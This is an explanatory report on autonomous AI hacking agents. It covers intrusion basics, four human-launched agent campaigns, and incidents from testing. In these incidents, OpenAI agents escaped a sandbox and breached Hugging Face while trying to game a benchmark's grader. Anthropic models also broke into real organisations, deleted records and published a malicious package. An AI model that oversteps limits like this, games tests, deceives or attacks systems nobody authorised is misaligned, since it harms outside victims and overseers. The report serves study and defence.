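# Can AI agents hack hardened computer systems on their own, and what do humans still decide?

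## How a break-in works, and what is disputed about AI agents

A cyberattack is an unauthorised action against a computer system that exposes the data on it, alters them, or keeps their owner from using them. Criminals, political activists and governments all mount such attacks. Organisations also hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. For most of the field's history, a person carried out each intrusion and used software for the tedious parts. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been building AI agents that take over much of the person's work. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that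 locks up data and demands payment) in which a language model did all the work took place in July 2026.

People disagree about how much an organisation with good defences should worry about hacking by AI agents. The disagreement is hard to understand without knowing roughly what an intruder does.

### An ordinary break-in

Harrow Freight is an imaginary company with 200 staff, a website where customers track parcels, and a login page for employees who work from home. A few dozen machines behind the website and login page hold the payroll, the contracts and a customer database.

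MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods by goal. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists fifteen goals for attacks on company networks. Five of them are enough to follow a break-in at Harrow.

Reconnaissance means finding out what there is to attack. Every machine on the internet has a numerical address, and each service it offers uses a numbered port. A port scan sends a message to one port after another, and the replies show which services are running. At Harrow, the scan finds the tracking site, the staff login page, a mail server, and a machine that somebody set up for a trade fair three years ago and never switched off. The company's website lists the names of the dispatch team.

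Harrow has a firewall, which UK Government Security's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* defines as hardware or software that prevents unauthorised access to or from a network. An outsider who tries to reach the customer database directly gets no reply. But the firewall has to let customers reach the tracking site and employees reach the login page, because the business depends on both. Whoever set up the trade-fair machine also opened a way through the firewall to it.

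The next step is initial access, or getting in. The trade-fair machine runs software with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The attacker has an exploit, a working method or program for using that flaw. Two years ago the software's maker published a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, but nobody at Harrow remembered the machine, so it was never updated. A vulnerability the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day. No patch exists for it, so even a company that installs every update the day it comes out has to rely on its other defences. Companies can also be exposed after a maker announces a flaw or releases a patch, because attackers can learn about the flaw too and may have an exploit ready before customers have finished updating.

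The attacker could also have got in without a software flaw, by stealing a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access. Suppose a dispatcher follows an emailed link to a convincing copy of Harrow's login page and types in a password. The attacker can then log in as the dispatcher. The firewall allows the traffic and the real login page accepts the password, both as designed. Practitioners mostly use "vulnerability" for flaws in software and settings, but the first definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for the term also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, a careless routine for resetting passwords would count.

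A dispatcher's account gives access to shipping orders and little else, so the attacker tries to gain wider permissions. MITRE calls this privilege escalation. The attacker might use a second flaw, this one in the machine's operating system, or an administrator's password that someone left in a notes file. Harrow could have made this harder by following the rule of least privilege, under which each person and program gets only the permissions the job requires.

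With an administrator's rights on one machine, the attacker can attempt lateral movement, which means moving from the first machine broken into to others on the same network. A firewall at the edge of the network cannot stop this traffic because it never crosses the edge. A company can limit lateral movement through segmentation, which means dividing its network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Harrow has not done this, and its trade-fair machine shares a network with payroll.

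Exfiltration is the theft itself, in which the attacker copies the customer database and sends it out disguised as ordinary traffic. Throughout the break-in, the attacker also pursues other goals in MITRE's catalogue, such as keeping access after a machine restarts, hiding, and disabling the tools staff use to detect intruders.

Real intrusions are messier. Exploits fail, passwords turn out to be old, and the attacker has to go back and look around again. At each step, someone has to read the results and decide what to try next, and skilled people's time is scarce and expensive. Harrow could have switched off the old machine, patched it, or put it on a separate network. Any of these would have blocked the attack through the trade-fair machine, but the dispatcher could still have typed a password into the wrong page.

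### How an AI agent differs from the older tools

Attackers and testers have long had automatic tools. Nessus scans machines for known vulnerabilities, and Metasploit delivers ready-made exploits. Happe and colleagues describe both as deterministic and rule-based. They say that repeated runs against the same target give much the same output, and that a trained person chooses the target and interprets the output. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that earlier security automation mostly followed a workflow set in advance and adapted when a person rewrote the rules.

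Attacks that run without a human at the keyboard are not new. A worm, for example, is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another on its own, but it can use only the methods its author built into it. A worm written for the flaw in Harrow's trade-fair machine would infect that machine but spread no further if the others lacked the flaw.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company published in December 2024, draws the line in a way that fits here. In a workflow, the language model and its tools follow code paths that a programmer has fixed. In an agent, the model directs the process itself and picks its tools as it goes. The mechanism is fairly simple, "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". (LLM stands for large language model.)

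At Harrow, the loop would go roughly like this. The operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running, supplies a goal, some tools and perhaps a starting address. The scaffold, a layer of ordinary software around the model, passes the model the goal and a list of the tools. The model writes out an action, such as a scan. The scaffold runs it and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. The result might show that the login page rejected a password, or that there is a forgotten machine the instructions didn't mention, which the agent can turn to instead. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. The operator can also add checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

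People still decide much about how an agent works. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes agents in legitimate use. Their designers define the goals, the conditions on which the agent acts and the information available to it, and the agent has privileges and access to particular tools. The guidance adds that such systems are intended to work without continuous human intervention, and that some can create further agents for parts of a task.

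Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents combine three properties that older tools had only separately. Their behaviour varies from run to run and is hard to explain even afterwards. Their effects are open-ended, because their instructions name an abstract goal rather than a particular flaw. Almost anybody can use them, because less skill is needed. Metasploit let many more people use exploits, but the operator still chose the target and the set of exploits was fixed. A network scanner can have catastrophic effects on the delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can get access to a power plant's network. In each case, a limit on one property compensated for the lack of a limit on another. Happe and colleagues think this compensation fails once all three limits are gone.

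Someone who writes an exploit for a single flaw can warn the software's maker and hold the exploit back until a patch is out, but someone who builds an agent has no single flaw to report. By one comparison, building an agent is closer to teaching students how to test systems than to writing a tool for one job. The agent can also become more capable without any work by its developer if somebody swaps in a newer model.

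### Two arguments about well-defended systems

People who accept this whole description still draw opposite conclusions from it. The reassuring argument goes:

1. People direct these tools. Somebody chooses the goal and sets the agent running.
2. An attack needs access, and the owner of a system can refuse access.
3. Hardened software, firewalls and professional practice stop whatever remains.
4. So hardened systems are safe.

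A "hardened" system is, roughly, one whose owner has fixed the known flaws, closed whatever does not need to be open, and has people watching it. Official advice often leans towards the view that hardening protects systems. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says that as AI models find new vulnerabilities, "the best line of defence remains effective security controls". This is a weaker claim than saying hardened systems are safe, and the guidance also tells organisations to have ways of detecting and containing intruders, which implies that some could still get in.

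The premise that people direct the tools supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Human direction gives investigators someone to look for and gives a well-meaning operator a chance to stop a mistake, but it does not protect the target. Happe and colleagues point out that human approval of an agent's steps is a safety measure against accidents but not a security measure against malice, because a criminal will approve the attack. The premise about access is sound as far as it goes, since every stage at Harrow needed something that Harrow could have withheld. But an owner who can refuse access may still fail to, and a login with a stolen password looks like an authorised one. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that good defences stop what remains, and it doesn't follow if they only slow an attacker down.

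The alarmed argument goes:

1. Agents need no step-by-step direction.
2. They find flaws and credentials faster than people can remove them.
3. They can try without limit.
4. So present defences will fail.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, think defenders no longer have the time they have always assumed they would have to patch a vulnerability after it becomes known. They argue that agents can be dangerous by excelling in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, without being better than people at everything. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents can make tailored attacks cheap enough to repeat across many victims by reading each victim's documents and working out what is valuable. The paper accepts that agents may not routinely discover zero-days, so its warning doesn't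 depend on them.

Whether AI agents find flaws faster than people remove them depends partly on how quickly defenders act. Almost any attacker could break into Harrow, which has left a machine unpatched for two years, but a company that patches within a day might keep attackers out. Defenders can also run agents over their own systems and fix the flaws they find. Adkins and colleagues expect this, but warn that the balance will tip completely towards attackers unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence arise. They call their forecasts speculation.

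Unlimited attempts make a break-in nearly certain only if each attempt has some chance of success and nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of getting in, and five thousand give over 99%. If *p* is zero, because there is no flaw to find and no password to steal, the chance stays at zero. Now suppose each attempt also carries a probability *d* that staff notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is *p* / (*p* + *d*), even with unlimited attempts. With *p* still at one in a thousand and *d* at one in a hundred, that is about 9%. These figures are only illustrations, and a real attacker who is shut out may come back by another route.

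The camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sabin (2026) writes in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences by running the methods people already use much faster, without inventing new ones. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expresses the same view in its title. Reassured readers will stress that familiar weaknesses have familiar remedies, while alarmed readers will stress the speed.

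Each argument can also be partly right, because its key terms are matters of degree. An operator who approves every command directs an agent, and so, to a much lesser degree, does one who types a single sentence and leaves the agent to run. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes AI systems at both ends of that range. All of them do better when skilled attackers use them, and they can increasingly act with minimal prompting. "Hardened" also covers a range, from a firm that has installed last month's patches to one that has also divided its network and has staff watching it at night.

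As stated, the two conclusions do not contradict each other, because one is about hardened systems and the other is about present defences, many of which are like Harrow's.

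## What it means for an attack to run without human steering

The reassuring argument begins with the premise that people direct AI agents. "Direct" covers several decisions, though, and a person can make some of them and leave the rest to the agent. An operation like the one at Harrow Freight involves at least five:

1. Who sets the goal, such as stealing data to sell or spying on a government?
2. Who picks the target? A person can name one company, or give a description that thousands of companies fit.
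3. Who supplies access and tools? An agent needs a language model, a scaffold, a machine to run on and attack software, and sometimes a stolen credential to start from.
4. Who approves each step? An agent may have to ask before every command, at a few points, or never.
5. Who makes use of the result, for example by reading the stolen files or selling them?

It can be hard to say which of two attacks is more autonomous, even when it is easy to list the decisions each agent made. Suppose one operator tells an agent to copy the customer database of Harrow, a freight company, and lets it run without approving any of its steps. A second operator tells an agent to find any freight company with an unpatched machine, but requires it to ask permission before it runs an exploit. The agent proposes Harrow, which the operator had never heard of, and the operator approves the exploit.

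People can also make these decisions well in advance. An operator who turns off an agent's permission prompts has approved thousands of later steps at once without knowing what they will be.

Figures for the share of work done by an AI can be misleading for a similar reason. If an operation takes 2,000 actions and a person makes five of them, the agent has done 99.75 per cent of the work. But if those five were decisions about whether to go on to the next stage, the person could have ended the operation at any of them.

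Under a narrow but workable definition, an attack runs without human steering if nobody approves individual steps or tells the agent what to try next between the launch and the break-in. A person may still have chosen the goal, the victim and the tools. Four campaigns that people launched on purpose, disclosed between November 2025 and November 2026, fit this definition to different degrees.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

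In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the group went after roughly thirty targets worldwide and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

The attackers put a good deal of work into equipping the agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, describes Claude Code running on a version of Linux made for penetration testing, with open-source testing tools that the model could call directly. Earlier attackers had mostly asked models to suggest commands, but this agent ran them itself. It went from reconnaissance through exploitation and lateral movement to exfiltration, deciding what to do next and which data to collect. The attackers set the real goal and hid it from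 the model. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* recounts that they made Claude believe it was doing a routine penetration test.

According to Anthropic's original report, people chose which organisations to attack, then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and they decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

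Security researchers soon raised doubts. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the network addresses the intruders used, for other defenders to check against their own records. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, saw nothing new in the methods. Few of the roughly thirty attempts succeeded, and Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as credentials that did not work.

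The doubts mostly concern how well the agent worked and whether outsiders can verify the account. They matter less to whether humans steered the attack. Even on Anthropic's own account, the campaign does not fit the narrow definition, because people approved each move to a more serious stage. Between approvals the agent ran unattended. Guru and colleagues considered this new enough to give the group 100 out of 100 on their scale of how far AI enables an attacker. The group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of attackers they rated medium-risk. They attributed the higher score to the group's use of an agent to chain the techniques together.

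Few attackers worked like this at the time. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, seen in 69 per cent of the accounts, was developing capabilities such as malware before an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used the model for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Yet 80 per cent of the 832 had used Claude Code, which is an agent, so we can't judge how much an attacker left to an agent just from knowing that they used one. Anthropic picked accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample.

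Fully autonomous attacks came within reach less than a year after Axios described them as out of reach in December 2025. At the time, Axios wrote that attackers still needed special tooling, human operators or ways of tricking the models.

### An agent that chose its own targets

On 7 May 2026 an agent spent a session looking for systems to break into. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the session's log and published its analysis that summer. The operator was a Chinese-speaking individual in Zhuhai who went by the names knaithe and KnYuan. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside an open-source framework called Hermes Agent, and took instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The operator had given it a search engine that indexes machines on the internet, along with written procedures for using it, and had set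 several other AI coding tools to run commands without asking permission.

The agent first targeted a serious, recently discovered vulnerability in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 Langflow installations and identified one that looked vulnerable. The exploit failed because it works only if the owner has turned on automatic login or made a certain kind of page public, and this owner had done neither.

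The agent then concluded that there were too few installations to justify more effort. It compared how widely ten families of software were used, looked through popular exploit code published that year, and chose n8n, a program for automating office workflows. The search engine listed 647,017 n8n installations, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones and probed roughly 40. Most did not respond, but three were running versions with the flaw. The n8n exploit needed a form that let anyone upload a file without logging in. One of the three systems had three forms, all of which required a login. The agent noticed this, checked more than 50 other systems, and found no open form on any of them, which is where the recovered log ends.

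So the autonomous phase failed because the agent had no exploitable target. The three n8n owners had not installed the patch, and Harrow's trade-fair machine would have looked much the same to the agent. The exploit failed against the three owners' systems because it also required an unsafe setting, and theirs was safe.

Unit 42 concludes that the margin of failure was narrow, and a rough calculation supports this. If a random sample of *n* systems contains no successes, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 100, that limit is 3 per cent, or about 750 of the 25,209 Chinese installations. The true figure could be zero, and nobody knows whether the agent's sample was representative. The agent stopped after checking well under 1 per cent of the systems on its list, so its failure is weak evidence about the rest.

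The same operator had more success by hand. In campaigns that Unit 42 describes as separate from the agent's work, the operator used ordinary scanning programs and different vulnerabilities to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers that hosted programming notebooks. One victim was a government body in Malaysia, which the operator attacked over several days and came back to later through a disguised connection. Unit 42's count of more than 460 attempted targets includes both the agent's attempts and the operator's. The results don't show that a person is the better hacker, because the agent and the operator were trying different flaws in different products.

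UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a notice from a security centre for Texas universities and agencies, says the operator sent one instruction and walked away. Unit 42 says more carefully that it could not recover any operator input after the initial task, so there may have been messages it didn't find. The operator certainly sent at least one other command at some point, because the agent was responding to a Telegram command when it started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole operation. Still, in the log, the agent drops one product, chooses another and sorts through possible victims with no sign of a person prompting it.

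UT Austin RSOC concludes from the choice of targets that being obscure protects nobody from an agent. A human attacker might decide that a community college in Texas is not worth an afternoon, but an agent has no need to ration its time. This is broadly right but a little overstated. Unit 42 thinks the agent probably sampled its list to save computing, which suggests that it still had some reason to limit its attempts. Even so, the agent worked quickly, and Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes.

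### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported another division of labour in a review of activity from the second quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker, probably after money, who first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its services. The attacker then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The operation collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

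According to Google, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the six hours include planning and building the campaign as well as running it. They do not seem to include the first break-in, which happened earlier and which Google's researchers do not attribute to the agents. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group known for tampering with open-source software, but SiliconANGLE does not name the attacker.

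In this attack, the steering came from playbooks prepared beforehand, which directed the scanning and harvesting. The agents repaired failures and changed network addresses without an operator. The attack therefore falls between the two designs that Anthropic's guide to building agents distinguishes, workflows that follow a fixed path and agents that find their own.

The access the attacker supplied mattered as much as the instructions. Because the agents worked from inside the first victim's cloud, their traffic came from that organisation's own addresses and looked legitimate.

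In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicts that criminals will be drawn to attacks that finish before defenders can respond. Approving each step would slow such an attack, since the agents would have to wait for a person every time. An attacker who wants speed therefore has a reason to give up control of the details, even if the agents don't make better choices than a person would.

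### exploit_agent

In that September report, Google said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, but two months later it said it had. The November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and the main evidence for that claim is a system the researchers call exploit_agent.

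A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the code before and after can work out where the flaw was. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Google's researchers think attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, since a patch narrows down where to look.

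No person was involved between the patch and the attack, but the operator had done a good deal of setup. Somebody had rented or taken over a server, installed the system, and connected it to several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running locally. Somebody also had to enter the access keys for the commercial models. The configuration file includes an instruction in Russian to put them "right here, not in the chat". The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network, and installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder send commands to a website's server. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers.

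It is less clear who chose the victims. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Some human choice seems likely, because software that attacks any unpatched site would not obviously end up with that group. A person may have restricted the system to those sites or supplied a list.

Accounts of the case differ on how much of the attack was autonomous. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. But the sentence he quotes from Google's report describes full automation only of finding a flaw and using it to get in. The server held separate scripts for what happened inside, such as exploring the network or copying the data, and a person may have run those by hand.

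Whether the automated attacks succeeded is a separate question. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, calls this the first case her team has identified in which an attacker used language models to automate the whole sequence "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, describes only a system set up to get as far as attempting a break-in. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits did not work.

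The stolen data on the server shows that somebody broke in, but not necessarily with exploit_agent, because the server also held password-guessing tools that could have produced the same files. Logs matching a particular victim's data to a particular automatic exploit would settle the question, and none of these four news accounts mentions any. Vanderlee has seen the evidence, however, and the simplest reading of her statement is that the system got in somewhere. It is reasonable to believe that some of the automated intrusions worked, but there is no basis for saying how many, or what share of attempts succeeded.

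A high failure rate would not be surprising. Otto reports that after the makers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them broken and probably written by AI. Such failures may not matter much for a system that runs by itself, as long as an occasional exploit works and nobody reacts to the others. But they can expose the system. According to Riley, agents that run without restriction leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect.

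Other attackers in the same quarter used agents to automate only separate steps of an attack. Riley describes one who used CAIRN, an open-source framework of several cooperating agents, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another who adapted a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia. Google's threshold marks the first case its researchers have seen, and many attackers may still use agents only for separate steps.

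An attack can run unattended without being sophisticated. Just Security reserves the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run, from start to finish, operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Nothing in the reports on exploit_agent suggests it could do this. It attacks known flaws in common software on machines whose owners are late in installing a patch.

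Outsiders learned of both exploit_agent and the Zhuhai operation because an operator had left a server open to the internet. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the group was using Anthropic's model. Careful attackers who run their own models would be much harder to find, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

### Which human decisions remain

The table compares the four campaigns on the five decisions. For the Zhuhai operator, it covers only the agent's session because a person carried out the successful attacks.

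| Campaign | Goal | Target | Access and tools | Approval of steps | Use of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | People | People chose about 30 targets | People built the scaffold and deceived the model | People, at about four to six points per intrusion | People decided which data to take |
| Agent session in May 2026, reported by Unit 42 | Operator | Agent chose the software and the systems | Operator supplied the model and search tools; agent downloaded exploits | No sign of any after the first task | Nothing to use, as the attempts failed |
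| Six-hour credential campaign, reported September 2026 | Attacker | Scanning that followed prepared playbooks | Attacker, including entry to a victim's cloud | None for repairs and changes of address; otherwise unclear | Not reported |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Operator | Unclear; operator probably favoured French sites | Operator supplied the server, models and keys | None between patch and exploit | Not reported; stolen data was on the server |

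"Humans direct these tools" can mean that a person approves what the agent does. A person did this at the main turning points of the espionage campaign, but not with exploit_agent or, as far as the log shows, in the May session. The phrase can also mean that a person picks the victim. The May session is evidence against that too, because the agent chose n8n and went through the list of systems by itself.

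A weaker claim still holds, which is that in all four campaigns a person wanted an attack to happen and gave an agent the means to carry it out. This claim would not cover an agent that broke into a system when nobody had asked it to attack anything. When somebody did launch the attack on purpose, a court might be able to hold somebody responsible.

An operator's attention used to limit how many victims one person could attack, and an agent that needs no approvals removes most of that limit. An operator who only sets the goal may not know the victim's name or be watching when the agent gets in, and so has no later chance to hesitate.

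The supply of tools is the only human decision in the table that an outsider can sometimes block. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests from the Zhuhai operator. It also said it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. The operator used DeepSeek's model to run the attacks instead. The operator of exploit_agent had connected models that ran locally, which no company can cut off by closing an account.

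## When agents attack targets that nobody chose

In each of those four campaigns, somebody wanted to break into other people's systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, although nobody had asked them to target it. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own in which agents targeted outsiders that nobody had chosen.

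### The test behind the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. There are 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

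Some of the 198 probably have no solution. The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the flaw named in the task can't be used to break in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For that investigation, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what the agents had done.

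The instructions required each agent to use only that one flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, but they escaped their test environment and reached the internet. When OpenAI first took responsibility on 21 July, it explained that it had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards because the filters in its public products would have hidden what the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

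OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700, at most a few per cent of the total, went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with more safeguards. Unsolved tasks seem to have driven the activity, since 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

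### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

Agents that were stuck looked for help online and inferred that Hugging Face might store material about ExploitGym. Accounts differ on what they wanted from it. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours they had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They hoped that records of other people's test runs on Hugging Face would show what the grader looked for.

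METR's explanation is probably the better one. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face worked mainly from logs of what the agents did. But METR had other AI agents do most of the reading. It found those agents unreliable, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

According to METR, the attack could not have helped the agents. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent that had worked out a flag could have submitted it.

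### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The credentials belonged to ordinary users and let the agents upload files. The dispatcher's stolen password at Harrow also opened a real account with few rights.

The agents still had to get from a user's account into the company's own machines. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload, and on 11 July agents found two zero-days in that process. No patches existed for these flaws, so installing updates promptly would not have kept the agents out. The agents uploaded files designed to trigger both flaws. One leaked secrets from a server, including credentials for internal systems, and the other let the agents run commands.

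Once inside, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, according to OpenAI's technical report. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform.

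Ordinary mistakes contributed more to this lateral movement than unknown flaws did. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, highlights a shared account that somebody had wrongly given administrator rights. One stolen credential for that account gave the agents access to several clusters. If Hugging Face had applied the rule of least privilege to the account, the same theft would have gained the agents much less.

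Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, including preparations on other companies' machines. About 44 per cent took place on 11 July, the day the agents got in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. Thousands of failures would take a human intruder weeks to work through, but the agents could replace a failed approach almost at once. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

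Willison goes further and concludes that the best models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. The intrusion isn't enough evidence for that, because a successful attack gives no information about the systems that agents tried and failed to enter. OpenAI's technical report mentions various other attempts that failed.

### What the agents took

The agents took little of what they could reach. Hugging Face says that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories. Agents copied some private test data into public datasets, in at least one case in encrypted form, which risked exposing the data to others. They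 also altered a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code that nobody merged.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Forlini quotes an employee who noticed that the agents sent destructive commands to the cloud service only in a mode that simulates the result. The agents' goals therefore limited the damage at least as much as Hugging Face's containment did. An extortionist with the same access could probably have done far more harm.

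Hugging Face's security staff cut the agents off on 13 July and made the intrusion public three days later without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. The agents had also used credentials they found in public to enter four accounts on four other online services. In two of those accounts, they only read data. OpenAI added on 28 July that its models had entered a few more accounts this way during other tests.

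In ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asks how a rural hospital could cope if a company as well secured as Hugging Face cannot defend itself. Hugging Face did have professional security staff, and its engineers did not know about the flaws the agents used to get in. But one misconfigured account gave access to several clusters, so the network was less secure than Hausenloy suggests. The intrusion is good evidence that agents can break into a professionally run company, but weaker evidence that they can break into one that also keeps permissions to a minimum.

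### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

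All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told in each prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts did not list which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

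In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used a credential leaked from one of them to log in to the database of a security vendor, which ought to be better protected than most companies. Because the agent had a working credential, the incident is weak evidence about whether the vendor's software had flaws.

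ABC News says that none of the first three victim organisations had detected the intrusion, while The State of AI says that two of the three had not.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was a simulation. The company has since withdrawn that judgement. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the setting was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped its attack, but that looks like luck, since it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were in bounds might have prevented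 the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5.

Newer models do this less often. In a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

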